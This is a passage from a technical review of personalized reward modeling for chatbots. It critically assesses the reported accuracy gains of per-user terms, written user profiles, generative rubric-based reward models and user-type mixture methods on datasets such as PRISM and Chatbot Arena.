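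For this method and these people, the experiment rules out a gain like LoRe's published 10 points, but not a gain of 1 point. The full sample of 200 people had about 45 test pairs each, so 60 people would have about 2,700. If the two models disagreed on 10% of the pairs, the standard error would be about 0.6 points with independent pairs and 1.4 points with the correlation of 0.1 assumed earlier. The small spread between runs suggests better precision only if each run tested different people.

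A larger test on PRISM would be possible. Ryan and colleagues split their version of the dataset into 280 users for training, 65 for validation and 378 for testing. They spread people with many and few pairs evenly across the groups, and remove pairs whose two responses the user rated less than 10% apart, where people's choices are probably least consistent. Six times as many test users would cut the standard error by more than half.

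Eldagla and colleagues found no gain from per-user terms for people in the training data, even though these people made many more choices and their individual tastes should have been easier to find. The 200 Community Alignment users had a median of 225 pairs each, and the per-user terms changed held-out accuracy by −0.07 points, with a standard deviation of 0.19. There was also no gain among people with at least 200 or at least 250 pairs.

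Tuning had selected the strongest penalty on per-user terms among the values it tried, which could have suppressed real differences between users. But when the researchers varied the penalty from zero to an even higher value, the effect on accuracy stayed within the noise. With no penalty, the effect was −0.12 points.

The result was similar for seen users in PRISM, 1,029 people with a median of 15 held-out pairs each. The model fitted to a person predicted their choices about as well as one fitted to a randomly chosen person, so the method had apparently learned little about individual tastes.

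Training on pooled choices raised the score on PRISM from 59.0% for the base model to 63.3% for the population term, a gain of 4.3 points that required no information about the user. The population term also worked nearly as well for users it wasn't trained on. Eldagla and colleagues divided 941 Community Alignment users into two halves and trained a model on each. On the second half's held-out pairs, the model trained on the first half scored 67.0%, compared with 67.2% for the model trained on the second half.

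The population term trained on PRISM worked less well on another dataset, Community Alignment, where it scored 59.8%, below the base model's 63.6%. In a separate experiment, a population term trained on Community Alignment scored 70.5% on that dataset. The datasets differ in their prompts and responses as well as their people, so this doesn't show that the two populations want different things. But a developer would gain far more by training a shared model on suitable data than by adding any per-user term from these experiments.

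LoRe did worse than the base model on Community Alignment even with the errors corrected. It had memorized its training pairs, predicting 99.5% of those choices but only 61% of the held-out ones. Reward Basis Decomposition predicted 72.5% and 67%. Almost all of that method's accuracy came from its population term, so LoRe's personalized predictions for people it had trained on were about 6 points less accurate than a well-fitted shared model's.

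### How strong a preference the method could detect

To test whether the method could detect individual preferences at all, Eldagla and colleagues added artificial ones, first to simulated users and then to the real response pairs from PRISM.

In the simulated data, users had opposite preferences on 37% of the distinct pairs. A single shared model scored 52.2%, close to guessing, while models fitted to each user scored 91.1%. The true rewards, which the researchers knew, predicted every choice. Over four runs, a user's own model was 40 points more accurate at predicting that user's choices than another user's model was.

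For PRISM, two groups of people had opposite planted preferences. The researchers measured preference strength as a multiple of the median length of the embedding difference between two responses. The table shows results for a randomly chosen direction; those for directions representing confident and fluent writing were much the same.

| Planted strength | Model fitted to the person | One model for everyone |
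|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54.2% | 57.3% |
| 0.5 | 87.7% | 57.3% |
| 4 | 89.8% | 53.2% |

Fitting a model to each person lowered the score by about 3 points when no preference was planted, and raised it by 30 points when one was planted at a strength of 0.5. PRISM therefore has enough choices per person for the method to recover a strong preference that divides people into two groups.

However, 0.5 is very strong. The embeddings have 4,096 dimensions, so if the difference between two responses pointed in a random direction, only about 1/64 of its length would lie along any one line. The planted component was half the median length, about 32 times as large. Real embeddings are not random in this way, but a person's liking for confident writing could easily be much weaker than the planted one.

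Detecting that preferences differ is also easier than identifying each person's taste. Even among simulated users, the method matched only about half to their own planted preferences, and the rest more closely to someone else's.

Eldagla and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one base model, with 8 billion parameters, kept its embeddings fixed, and represented each user's taste as a direction in the embedding space. This approach would have difficulty capturing preferences that depend on context, such as those of a user who wants religious language when grieving but not when asking for medical advice. It could also miss tastes that the base model's embeddings barely capture. The researchers therefore conclude that their per-user terms gave no reliable benefit under these conditions, without claiming that everyone has the same preferences.

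### Correcting for how people use a rating scale

Some differences between people, such as how they use a rating scale, are easy to measure, but modeling them can't improve pairwise accuracy. Some PRISM participants generally gave high scores or used only a narrow part of the 100-point scale. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) corrects for these habits without changing the reward model.

The reward model itself is shared. Raj trained a language model with 7 billion parameters on 21,474 pairs from 1,113 participants. On 5,402 pairs from 278 others, it was 64.0% accurate, with a 95% interval of 62.7% to 65.3%. The correction then converts the model's score, r, into a prediction of the rating that person j would give:

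predicted rating = α_j × r + β_j.

The offset β_j represents how generous the person is, and the slope α_j represents how far apart they place good and bad responses.

Suppose the shared model scores the secular reply 2.0 and the religious reply 1.2. For a generous rater with a slope of 10 and an offset of 70, the predicted ratings are 90 and 82. For a stricter rater with a slope of 20 and an offset of 20, they are 60 and 44. Both raters are predicted to rate the secular reply higher. If Ana prefers the religious reply, no combination of offset and positive slope can correct the prediction. Only a negative slope would reverse the order, and it would reverse every other pair she judged too.

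Estimating a slope and an offset from a few ratings is unreliable, so Raj pulls each person's estimates towards the population average. The weight on the person's own estimate is

τ² / (τ² + V),

where τ² is how much the true values vary between people and V is the sampling variance of that person's estimate. If the two are equal, someone with an estimated slope of 20 in a population averaging 10 gets a slope of 15. With more ratings, V falls and the person's own estimate counts for more.

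Across 1,394 PRISM participants, this correction reduced the root mean square error of predicted ratings from 25.5 to 23.3 points on the 100-point scale, or 8.6%. The reduction was 5.9% when Raj tested on whole conversations left out of the fitting. The correction helped once a person had given at least five ratings, but with about three it did worse than applying the average slope and offset to everyone.

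Pairwise accuracy was 68.3% both before and after the correction, even though one participant in the group had a slightly negative slope. This is higher than the 64.0% for unseen users, partly because the reward model had probably been trained on most of these participants' choices.

Most of the improvement in predicted ratings came from correcting offsets, which alone reduced the error by 7.5%, compared with 0.7% for slopes alone. As Xu and colleagues pointed out, an offset cancels when a model compares two responses. The largest differences between people in this analysis of PRISM therefore don't affect which response a person prefers. A developer who measured personalization by the error in predicted ratings would find a benefit that doesn't appear in pairwise accuracy.

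The model should still predict choices with more confidence for people with steep slopes, because they separate responses more sharply. The correction lowered the average log loss on held-out pairs by 5.7%, but the loss on a typical pair barely changed, and a minority of people accounted for the gain. This could matter to a developer who trains a chatbot on the size of reward differences, but not to one who only picks the highest-scoring of several drafts.

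Raj also reports much larger gains in pairwise accuracy from a different procedure. The procedure uses the corrected scores to relabel which response in each training pair is better, then trains a new chatbot on the relabeled pairs. For participants outside the training data, accuracy rose by 8.8 points with one language model (a single training run) and by 12.9 points with another (an average of seven runs).

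These gains are probably not from personalization. With a positive slope, the corrected scores rank every pair as the shared model does, so labels based on that ranking would be the shared model's predictions. The new chatbot also isn't described as receiving any information about the unseen users. Whether the gains are real depends on the test labels, and the brief description doesn't make clear where those came from. If they were the participants' original choices, training on the shared model's cleaner labels may have helped. If Raj relabeled the test pairs too, the higher accuracy would mostly measure agreement with the shared model.

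## Personalizing from a written profile or past conversations

The fitted models describe Ana with a short list of numbers. A reward model built on a language model can take a description of her in words. One or two of her choices might be enough to write "welcomes religious language", and the model can already recognize religious language to some extent. But on real people's choices, reward models trained with such descriptions in their input have scored between 2.5 points below and 3.1 points above a shared model, and the 3.1-point gain was for people in the training data. Another method, which writes its own scoring criteria for each user, gained 2 to 5.5 points, but it also differs from the shared model in ways other than using information about the user.

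### From a user's history to a scored pair

Suppose Ana asked how to prepare for an operation and picked the reply that suggested a prayer as well as a checklist. She then picked a psalm over a poem for a wedding reading, and the shorter of two replies about unblocking a sink. A summarizer, a language model instructed to describe the user, turns these choices into a profile: "Welcomes religious language on personal matters. Wants brief answers to practical questions."

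The developer puts the profile in the reward model's input, along with the prompt and response. For the message about a loss, the shared model scored the secular reply 2.0 and the religious one 1.2, which gives a 31% chance that Ana picks the religious reply. With her profile in the input, the model might score the religious reply 1.6 and the secular one 0.4, which raises the chance to 77%. For Ben, the developer uses the same model parameters and replaces Ana's profile with his.

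Two variations are common. With in-context learning, a developer puts the past choices into the input instead of a summary. With LLM-as-a-judge, the developer shows a general-purpose chatbot the profile and both responses and asks which one the user would prefer. LLM-as-a-judge needs no training, but the chatbot doesn't learn from the pooled choices.

### Training the summarizer and the reward model together

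An untrained summarizer may describe the wrong things about a user. In one test with simulated users who preferred either cats or dogs, the summarizer wrote that a user liked short, factual information, which doesn't help predict whether that user will pick the response about cats. Nam, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Summarize User Information for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, propose PLUS, which trains the summarizer on how well its summaries predict users' choices.

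Training alternates between the two models. First, the summarizer writes a summary. Its reward is the logarithm of the probability that the reward model, given that summary, assigns to the user's actual choice. If a summary that mentions Ana's faith leads to a probability of 82%, the reward is −0.20. If one that mentions only brevity leads to 38%, the reward is −0.97. Reinforcement learning makes summaries like the first more likely. The developer then trains the reward model on the new summaries.

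Training the summarizer and the reward model together worked better than training either one alone. On UF-P-2, a dataset of simulated users who favour either helpfulness or honesty, accuracy was 69.4% with joint training, 59.9% when only the reward model was trained, and 53.5% when only the summarizer was trained. Summaries from GPT-4o, a much larger model, gave 59.3%, even with a larger trained reward model.

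Nam and colleagues report improvements of 11–77% over a shared Bradley–Terry model. These are relative increases, and all of them come from simulated users. The table gives the gains in points, with ranges where the researchers tested three reward models.

| Simulated users | Shared model | PLUS | Gain | Reward model given the true preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats or dogs | 44.2% | 99.8% | +55.7 points | 100% |
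| UF-P-2 | 57.4–58.8% | 66.9–69.9% | +9.5 to +11.3 points | 68.0–69.1% |
| UF-P-4 | 53.5–56.4% | 62.1–62.8% | +6.2 to +8.6 points | 70.6–73.8% |

The 11% corresponds to the gain of 6.2 points on UF-P-4. The 77% is for the cats and dogs dataset, although the accuracies in the table give 126%. Neither 77% nor 126% is informative, because half of these users prefer cats and half prefer dogs, so no shared model can be expected to beat 50%. VPL and in-context learning also reached 100%. For the other two datasets, the researchers kept only pairs on which the simulated users disagreed, which raises the maximum possible gain from personalization.

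In a more interesting test, training covered only cats and dogs, but the new users preferred rabbits or birds. PLUS scored 93.7%, in-context learning 72.5%, the shared model 49.5% and VPL 44.8%. The error margins are wide, about 10 points either way for PLUS. Still, one would expect text to do better than a latent vector here, because VPL's encoder had never needed to represent a liking for rabbits, whereas a language model can already interpret the phrase "prefers rabbits".

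Nam and colleagues trained on data from 1,000 real people in PRISM and tested on a held-out conversation from each. PLUS scored 62.9%, 3.1 points above the shared model's 59.8%. However, these users were seen in training, and the baseline was weak. In the same comparison, distributional preference learning, which predicts the spread of rewards across the population but uses no information about the individual, scored 61.8%, 1.1 points below PLUS. Shared models that other groups trained on PRISM scored about 62% to 65%, on different splits of the data. Nam and colleagues acknowledge that PLUS, VPL and in-context learning all perform poorly for participants absent from training.

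GPT-4o also answered new prompts for 308 unseen participants, with and without a PLUS summary. The answers with a summary had a 72% win rate, but a reward model, not a person, picked the winners, based on what each participant had rated as important in a survey. A reward model of that kind predicted seen participants' real choices only 62.6% of the time. The win rate is evidence that the summaries move GPT-4o's answers towards what this reward model scores highly given the survey ratings, but it doesn't establish whether the participants would have preferred those answers.

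### Inferring a persona from past choices

SynthesizeMe, a method from Ryan and colleagues, describes a user without training a summarizer. A language model looks at two responses, guesses which one the user preferred and explains why. The method discards the explanations that led to wrong guesses. It repeats this ten times on random subsets of the user's choices and keeps the set of explanations that best predicts a few of the user's other choices. The language model then writes a persona from those explanations. Finally, the method makes ten more attempts, with the persona in the prompt, to select past choices to include as examples.

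Checking explanations against held-out choices is sensible, but users in this setting typically have only 5 to 15 pairs in total. If five pairs are held out and each of the ten attempts predicts the choices by independent coin tosses, there is an 87% chance that at least one attempt gets four or more right. The real attempts are neither independent nor pure guesses, but an explanation can still easily pass the check by chance.

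Ryan and colleagues tested SynthesizeMe on real choices by 89 Chatbot Arena users and 378 PRISM participants. They trained shared reward models of three sizes, then trained them again with SynthesizeMe's text in the input. The training data excluded only the test pairs, so it seems to have included earlier choices by the test users, who are therefore not strictly unseen.

| Dataset and model size | Shared model | Change with persona | Change with persona and examples |
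|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, 3 billion parameters | 69.0% | 0.0 | −2.5 |
| Chatbot Arena, 8 billion | 68.3% | −1.1 | +1.4 |
| Chatbot Arena, 70 billion | 71.5% | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| PRISM, 3 billion | 61.7% | −0.1 | −0.4 |
| PRISM, 8 billion | 64.3% | −1.2 | −1.6 |
| PRISM, 70 billion | 63.5% | +0.5 | −0.1 |

The twelve changes average −0.3 points. Ryan and colleagues say that the improvements fall within the confidence intervals, and they mainly recommend SynthesizeMe for prompted judges. The reward models may have had little chance to learn to use the personas. On Chatbot Arena, most users had too little data for a persona, so only 18% of the training pairs included one.

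The advertised improvement of 4.4% is the difference, in percentage points, between two ways of giving a prompted judge information about the user. On Chatbot Arena, the largest judge scored 62.0% with personas and examples, 57.6% with a running list of facts about the user (in the style of ChatGPT's memory), and 56.7% with no user information. The shared model of the same size, trained on pooled choices, scored 71.5%. Training therefore added about 15 points, compared with about 5 from describing the user.

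### Writing a scoring rubric for each user

A fixed persona can't easily capture that the same person wants religious comfort when grieving and brevity when her sink is blocked. *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a generative reward model, which writes out an evaluation before giving a score. The model uses three of the user's past choices and the current prompt to write a persona and derive a weighted list of criteria for that prompt.

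For the message about a loss, Ana's rubric might give religious comfort a weight of 50%, warmth 30% and brevity 20%. The religious reply would score 7.8 if it earned 9, 7 and 6 out of 10 on these criteria, and the secular reply would score 4.8 if it earned 2, 8 and 7.

Training has three stages. The model first imitates evaluations written by OpenAI's o3. It then goes through reinforcement learning, with the reward

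0.5 × coverage + 1.0 × correctness.

For coverage, another language model rates from 0 to 1 how well the evaluation reflects the user's stated preferences, or inferred ones if the user stated none. Correctness is 1 if the evaluation ranks the chosen response higher and 0 otherwise. The last stage adds progressively harder pairs and drops the coverage term.

P-GenRM can also use more computation at test time. It can write several rubrics for the same user and average the resulting scores, and it can use the preferences of similar users. To find similar users, the developer converts the written preference analyses into embeddings, sorts them into 50 clusters, and represents each cluster by a central point called a user prototype. Further training adjusts the prototypes to help predict the choices of users in their clusters. P-GenRM assigns a new user to the nearest prototype, finds the most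 similar users there, and scores the responses again using those users' preferences. The final score adds the average from the user's own rubrics to the average from the similar users' preferences, giving them equal weight.

The table shows the results for real people with the version that has 8 billion parameters.

| Model | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Shared model | 67.2% | 63.3% |
| Shared model with SynthesizeMe | 69.8% | 62.8% |
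| P-GenRM | 72.7% | 65.3% |
| P-GenRM, 32 rubrics for the user | 75.6% | 67.7% |
| P-GenRM, 16 rubrics for the user and 8 similar users | 75.9% | 68.1% |
| P-GenRM, 8 similar users only | 66.9% | 57.7% |

The gain over the shared model is 5.5 points on Chatbot Arena and 2.1 on PRISM. With 70 billion parameters, the gains are 2.3 and 2.8 points. The advertised 2.31% matches the average lead in points over the shared model with SynthesizeMe, across both datasets and model sizes. The additional 3% is the 16-and-8 version's average lead over P-GenRM without the extra computation.

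These are the largest credible gains for real people so far, but personalization may not explain all of them. The shared model outputs a score directly, while P-GenRM writes out its reasoning in a way it learned from a stronger model. A generative model with the same training but no user history might also beat the shared model. Zhang and colleagues' ablations remove stages of training but keep the user history, so they don't show how much of the gain comes from personalization. Averaging many evaluations would probably help a shared generative model too.

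Two other results suggest that a user's history matters, though neither measures how much. When P-GenRM used only the preferences of eight similar users, accuracy fell by 5.8 points on Chatbot Arena and 7.7 on PRISM. The PRISM score was well below the shared model's, so some of the fall must have come from other people's preferences making the predictions worse, as in the earlier tests with a stranger's history. Zhang and colleagues also trained versions with one, two, three and four past choices per user, which scored 59.8%, 64.6%, 72.7% and 72.5% on Chatbot Arena. Oddly, the third choice added 8 points and the fourth added nothing. The version with one choice was also 7 points worse than the shared model, although it could have ignored that choice and judged the responses on general quality.

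Borrowing from similar users contributes little of the extra 3 points. Accuracy on the two datasets was 73.7% and 66.2% with four rubrics for the user and four similar users, and 73.6% and 65.8% with eight rubrics for the user alone. Those differences are smaller than the standard errors. Going from 8 to 16 similar users lowered accuracy by more than 3 points on both datasets.

It is also unclear how many of the test users were new. The benchmark reserves 89 Chatbot Arena users and 378 PRISM participants for testing, but Zhang and colleagues say their evaluation data came from 131 and 720 people, roughly the totals for the whole benchmark.

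A separate test of how P-GenRM generalizes to new users used grades from language models instead of people's choices. Six language models answered questions from a dataset called LaMP-QA, and three others graded the answers against a list of each user's needs. P-GenRM then ranked the six models, using three past interactions per user. Its rank correlation with the grades averaged 0.64 over three subject areas, compared with 0.58 for SynthesizeMe. With only six models to rank, the correlation can change only in steps of 0.057, and P-GenRM led by exactly one step in each subject area.

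### Benchmarks that measure fit to a profile

*Personalized RewardBench* also draws on LaMP-QA, whose questions come from the Stack Exchange websites. Each question has a longer explanation of what the user needed, which a language model turned into a rubric of several points. Human annotators checked the rubrics. For each of 2,830 questions, Gemini-3-Flash then wrote a "chosen" response with instructions to cover the rubric and a "rejected" one with instructions to avoid it.

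The users who asked the questions didn't choose between the two responses, so the benchmark measures whether a reward model favours the response that fits a rubric. That is reasonable to test, but a user might have preferred the other response for its tone, or because it raised something they hadn't thought to ask for.

In this test, the models received no profile, history or rubric. The best model, Gemini-3-Flash, scored 72.4% on arts, 75.9% on lifestyle and 75.5% on society. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 67% to 74%, and GPT-5.1 scored 65% to 71%. The researchers take the failure to reach 76% as evidence that current models struggle with personalization, but these scores measure how often a model can pick the response that suits a user it knows nothing about. When Gemini-3-Flash received both the profile and the true rubric, it scored between 97.8% and 99.1%.

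Models could beat 50% without a profile partly because the chosen responses were also better in general. Human raters gave them 4.9 to 5.0 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 4.3 to 4.6 for the rejected ones. The chosen and rejected responses also differed enough in style that a classifier that counted only common function words, such as "the" and "of", identified the chosen one 61% to 65% of the time.

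Adding a profile had mixed effects on accuracy. Pasting a user's past questions into the input of ready-made reward models made them less accurate. Training a separate model to predict the rubric from those questions recovered the loss and often produced a small gain. In Bradley–Terry models trained with and without a written persona, the persona raised accuracy by 1.4 to 2.7 points for a model with 8 billion parameters but lowered it by 1.0 to 2.6 points for a more accurate model with 3 billion. The gains may be understated because, according to a fuller description of the experiment, the version without a persona also received some user context.

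The researchers argue that their benchmark predicts which reward models will produce better chatbots. It predicted this better than the two datasets in Ryan and colleagues' benchmark, but its rank correlation with the chatbots' quality was only 0.26 when the reward model picked the best of 16 drafts and 0.37 when it was used to train the chatbot. Both figures come from six reward models, which is too few to reliably distinguish correlations of that size from zero. The judge that rated the chatbots also used the same rubrics as the benchmark.

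PersRM-R1, a reward model that infers personal preferences from examples, raises a similar problem. Its high accuracy comes from tests built on authors' writing samples, in which the preferred text is the one that matches the author. Recognizing how a person writes is different from predicting what they want to read, since a novelist known for long sentences may want a chatbot to answer in short ones.

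### Language models as judges with a user's history

Real people's tastes are easier to put into words than the artificial rules that chatbots from 2024 failed to infer. Judges have sometimes done better when given information about the user. The table compares each judge with and without that information.

| Judge | Test | Information about the user | Accuracy without it | Accuracy with it | Change |
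|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 308 new PRISM users | PLUS summary | 65.9% | 72.1% | +6.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 308 new PRISM users | PLUS summary | 74.4% | 74.4% | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Filtered PRISM | SynthesizeMe | 56.5% | 57.8% | +1.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Filtered Chatbot Arena | SynthesizeMe | 68.1% | 66.4% | −1.8 |
| o3 | Filtered PRISM | P-GenRM's prompt | 56.3% | 63.9% | +7.5 |
| o3 | Filtered Chatbot Arena | P-GenRM's prompt | 64.5% | 69.1% | +4.7 |

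For new PRISM users, GPT-4.1 without a summary scored 8.5 points higher than GPT-4o without one. This gain was larger than the one GPT-4o got from the summary. Giving GPT-4.1 the summary did not improve its score, but the test was small and could have missed a gain of a few points.

The large gain for o3 on PRISM may come partly from the participants' own words, because P-GenRM's prompt has a place for users' stated wishes as well as their past choices. Even with the user's history, o3, a much more capable model, was only 0.6 points more accurate on PRISM and 1.9 points more accurate on Chatbot Arena than the shared model, which has 8 billion parameters and was trained on pooled choices.

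All the judges in the table date from 2024 or 2025, and newer models have since replaced them. The newer models may be better at inferring a person's tastes, but they may also be better at judging responses without information about the user. A developer who repeats the experiment with a current model needs to measure its accuracy both with and without that information.

### Text profiles compared with fitted weights

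Text has a clear advantage for a user who has made no choices, because a profile can start from a sign-up form. In a preliminary test by Zhang and colleagues on a sample of PRISM, o3 scored 62.4% with no user information. Its score rose to 64.2% with participants' written instructions for their ideal chatbot, 64.0% with a persona inferred from their past choices, and 63.3% with basic demographic details. The results have no margins of error, so the order of these three kinds of information is uncertain. In Ryan and colleagues' experiment, demographic details raised the smallest judge's score by 3.3 points and lowered the largest judge's by 0.5.

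PLUS can also summarize past conversations that contain no comparisons. Its accuracy on UF-P-2 was 68.3% when the history included only the preferred responses, close to the 69.4% it reached when the history included the rejected ones too. However, the preferred-only test left out the responses that the simulated users would have rejected, while a real user's past conversations include answers the user disliked.

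Ana can also read a profile. Weights of 0.64 and 0.36 on two unnamed components would mean nothing to her, but she could delete a sentence that described her as wanting religious advice on medical questions. Nam and colleagues suggest letting users edit their summaries but didn't test it. Editing helps only if the reward model responds to the change as a person would expect. A developer could check this by reversing one statement in a profile and measuring whether the scores of the relevant responses move in the right direction.

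A readable profile may still be wrong. Ryan and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini judge whether their personas strongly matched the sentence or two in which PRISM participants had said what they wanted from a chatbot. Personas from the largest model matched the right person's statement 56% of the time, but they also matched a random person's statement 46% to 47% of the time. Most of the apparent agreement therefore came from traits that would suit almost anyone. A PLUS summary of one PRISM participant also includes such a trait, a preference for "a balanced response between detail and brevity".

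Vague traits in a profile are mostly harmless, but invented ones can make the reward model's predictions worse. If Ana once picked a reply that mentioned prayer because it was the clearer of the two, a summarizer may write that she is devout, and the reward model will apply this to every later prompt. Fitted weights can make the same mistake, but a penalty can keep them near the population average until more choices support the difference. A written profile has no such penalty, so the summarizer would have to put into words how uncertain the trait is, and the reward model would have to give those words the right weight.

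Text also takes more computation to use than fitted weights, which need only a quick fit for each user and a weighted sum for each response. A text profile lengthens the input every time the model scores a response, and a generative model also has to write an evaluation. On eight data-centre GPUs, P-GenRM took 14 minutes to process the Chatbot Arena test set, and 23 minutes with 16 rubrics and eight similar users. Judging the same set with o3 through an online service took 86 minutes. An assistant that uses the reward model to choose among several drafts has to repeat this computation for every reply.

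## How many user types are enough

A developer can also train a few reward models in advance, one per user type, and assign each new user to one of them or to a blend. *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (2026) gives the usual reason for this compromise, which is that a separate model for each user would be impractical and a single model for everyone would not be optimal.

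The largest gains from modeling user types come from data in which researchers created two groups of users and then trained with two types. Researchers have not found a consistent number of types for real people.

### Sorting users into types

Developers usually find the types with an algorithm called expectation–maximization (EM), which needs no information about which users belong together. The developer picks the number of types, K, starts with K slightly different reward models, and repeats three steps:

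1. Calculate each user's probability of belonging to each type, based on how well that type's model predicts the user's choices.
2. Refit each type's model to everyone's choices, weighting each choice by the probability that the person who made it belongs to that type.
3. Set each type's share of the population to its average membership probability.

The loop ends when the probabilities stop changing. The starting models have to differ, because identical ones would give every user equal probabilities and then receive identical updates.

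Step 1 is Bayes' rule. If η_k is the current share of type k, and P_k(j) is the probability that its model gives to the user's jth choice, then

P(user is type k) = η_k × P_k(1) × P_k(2) × … / (the same product summed over all types).

Suppose Ana has made three choices. Type A's model gives them probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, which multiply to 0.336. Type B's model gives them 0.4, 0.5 and 0.5, which multiply to 0.1. If the types are equally common, the probability that Ana is type A is 0.336/(0.336 + 0.1), or 77%. If a fifth of users are type A, that probability drops to 46%. In step 2, if the types are equally common, each of her choices gets a weight of 0.77 when the developer refits type A's model and 0.23 when the developer refits type B's.

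*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2024) uses this loop to train K chatbots instead of K reward models. Its method, EM-DPO, builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a chatbot on people's choices without a separate reward model. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) assigns each user entirely to the type that best predicts their choices, so Ana would count fully as type A despite the 23% chance that she is type B.

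After training, a new user needs only step 1. The developer can use the most probable type's model or average the types' predictions, weighted by each type's probability. If type A's model gives a 90% chance that Ana picks a certain response and type B's gives 20%, the weighted average is 74%.

A high membership probability is weak evidence that the types are real. Suppose type A's model gives each of a user's choices a probability of 0.65 and type B's gives 0.60, so neither describes the user well. The calculated probability that the user belongs to type A is still 83% after 20 choices and 99.97% after 100. The formula assumes that one of the types is correct, so small differences in fit add up to near certainty over many choices.

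User types also can't be identified from some data. Chidambaram and colleagues prove that when rewards are weighted sums of known features, the mix of preferences in a population can't be identified from one choice between two responses per user, however many users there are. It can be identified if each user instead makes one choice among three responses.

The populations in the choice game show why. In both the divided and the uniform population, 66% of choices between the two replies to the grieving user went to the secular one. Suppose a second religious reply, just as good as the first, is added. In the uniform population, it draws users from both original replies in proportion to their popularity, and the secular share falls to 49%. In the divided population, it mostly draws users like Ana, who would otherwise have picked the first religious reply, so the secular share falls only to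 59%. Community Alignment contains this kind of evidence because its annotators pick the best of four replies.

Forcing people to choose can also create apparent disagreement. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines whether disagreement in pairwise data reflects lasting differences between people, ties hidden by the forced choice, or both. A mixture model may fit a user type to choices that are really ties.

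### Types and rank

The number of types is different from the rank, which is the number of shared components in a weighted sum. Three independent components can describe millions of users who each have different weights and form no clusters. Barreto and colleagues simulated users who each like or dislike 13 features, which gives 8,192 types, but 13 components describe all of them exactly.

A simpler example has two components, religious comfort and practical advice. A user puts weight w on the first and 1 − w on the second, and users' values of w are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The rank is 2, and one fitted number per user captures each user's taste. But there are no natural types, so any division into types is arbitrary. The table shows the results when the developer divides the range into K equal parts and serves each user with the model for the middle of their part. It assumes consistent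 users, perfect assignment, and test pairs whose tipping points (the value of w at which a user would switch responses) are also spread evenly.

| Types | Variance in users' weights explained | Accuracy where the components disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 75% |
| 2 | 75% | 87.5% |
| 3 | 89% | 91.7% |
| 5 | 96% | 95% |
| 10 | 99% | 97.5% |
| A fitted weight for each user | 100% | 100% |

Each added user type improves accuracy, but by less than the one before. If the components disagree on 27% of all pairs, going from one type to two adds 3.4 points to overall accuracy, while going from three to ten adds only 1.6. Errors in assigning users to types could easily cancel that 1.6-point gain.

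Types are the better description when users fall into real clusters. If every user has a w of either 0.1 or 0.9, a developer only has to work out which group a new user belongs to, and a few of that user's choices may be enough.

### PAL's prototypes

*PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which appeared in the earlier comparisons, allows for both possibilities. It gives each user an "ideal point" in the same space where a neural network places the responses. The closer a response is to that point, the more the user should like it. Each ideal point is a weighted average of K shared prototypes, with weights that can't be negative and add up to one. A user with all their weight on one prototype is a pure type, and anyone else is a blend.

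In a second version, each prototype turns the prompt into a direction, g_k(x), and the network turns the response into another, f(y). The reward is

r(x, y, u) = w₁ f(y)·g₁(x) + … + w_K f(y)·g_K(x).

This is a weighted sum of K component scores, as in LoRe, so K is also the model's rank. With one prototype for religious comfort and one for practical advice, weights of 0.8 and 0.2 give the same rewards we calculated for Ana earlier.

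A PAL weight of 0.77 describes a mixed taste, and more choices from Ana only make the estimate more precise. An EM membership probability of 77% instead expresses uncertainty about which type she is, and it usually approaches 0 or 1 as she makes more choices.

With PAL, as with LoRe, the developer fits only the weights for a new user, and can use the seen users' average weights until the new user has made some choices. Chen and colleagues point out that PAL can't represent anyone who lies outside the range of its prototypes. For example, if the prototypes are religious comfort and practical advice, no blend of them describes a user who cares only about brevity.

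More prototypes widen that range but require more data. Chen and colleagues bound the extra error on new users for a simplified, linear version of PAL. Suppose N seen users make m choices each, a new user also makes m choices, and D numbers represent each response. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound is

√((D² + DK²)/N) + √(K/m).

The first term is the error from learning the shared parts, and the second is the error from locating the new user among the prototypes. Quadrupling the number of prototypes, K, requires four times as many comparisons from the new user to keep the second term the same. The bound is an upper limit, but in the paper's simulations new users also needed more comparisons as K rose.

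Chen and colleagues report a gain of 36 points for unseen users on the Reddit summaries, but the preferences in that test are artificial. An earlier group had relabeled the choices of ten labelers so that some always preferred the longer summary and the rest the shorter one. Chen and colleagues created the unseen users by relabeling the choices of 31 other labelers in the same way, with a randomly chosen 70% preferring longer summaries. They trained PAL with two prototypes, which is also the number of groups in the data. After ten choices from each new user, PAL scored 91.6%, compared with 55.4% for a single chatbot trained with DPO.

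That shared baseline was weak. A shared rule that always predicts the longer summary would be right for about 70% of the unseen users. A personalized model could beat that rule by at most about 30 points, and PAL beats it by about 22.

On the same data, using more user types than there were groups of users did not clearly help. An earlier method with five clusters scored 91.1% for seen users, and a version with a separate embedding for each user scored 91.0%. PAL scored 92.8% with two prototypes and 60.0% with one.

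In a simulation with three true prototypes, PAL's accuracy on held-out pairs was 72.2% with one prototype, 84.0% with two and 91.3% with three. In another simulation, each user had one of two to six interests, such as art or mathematics, and agreed with statements that matched it. Accuracy for seen users approached 100% as the number of prototypes reached the number of interests, given enough users and comparisons.

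For Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of real people's choices between AI-generated images, Chen and colleagues set K to 1 because they reasoned that the dataset's strict rubric had left little individual taste to model. PAL scored 70.0% and the previous best model 68.0%, both trained on the same version of the data. With one prototype, PAL is a shared model, so none of that 2-point gain comes from personalization. In the earlier comparisons on real people's text preferences, PAL's results for unseen users ranged from 2.8 points below the shared model to 4.9 above it.

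### Two types in MaxMin-RLHF

Chakraborty and colleagues also matched the number of types to the number of groups. They used GPT-4 to simulate 80 users, 40 in each of two groups with different preferences. They trained two reward models on 60 of the users and used the models to assign the other 20 to clusters. In all three of their datasets, every user was in the correct cluster after the fourth round of EM. The algorithm can recover two groups built into the data, but the experiment doesn't show how many groups real people form.

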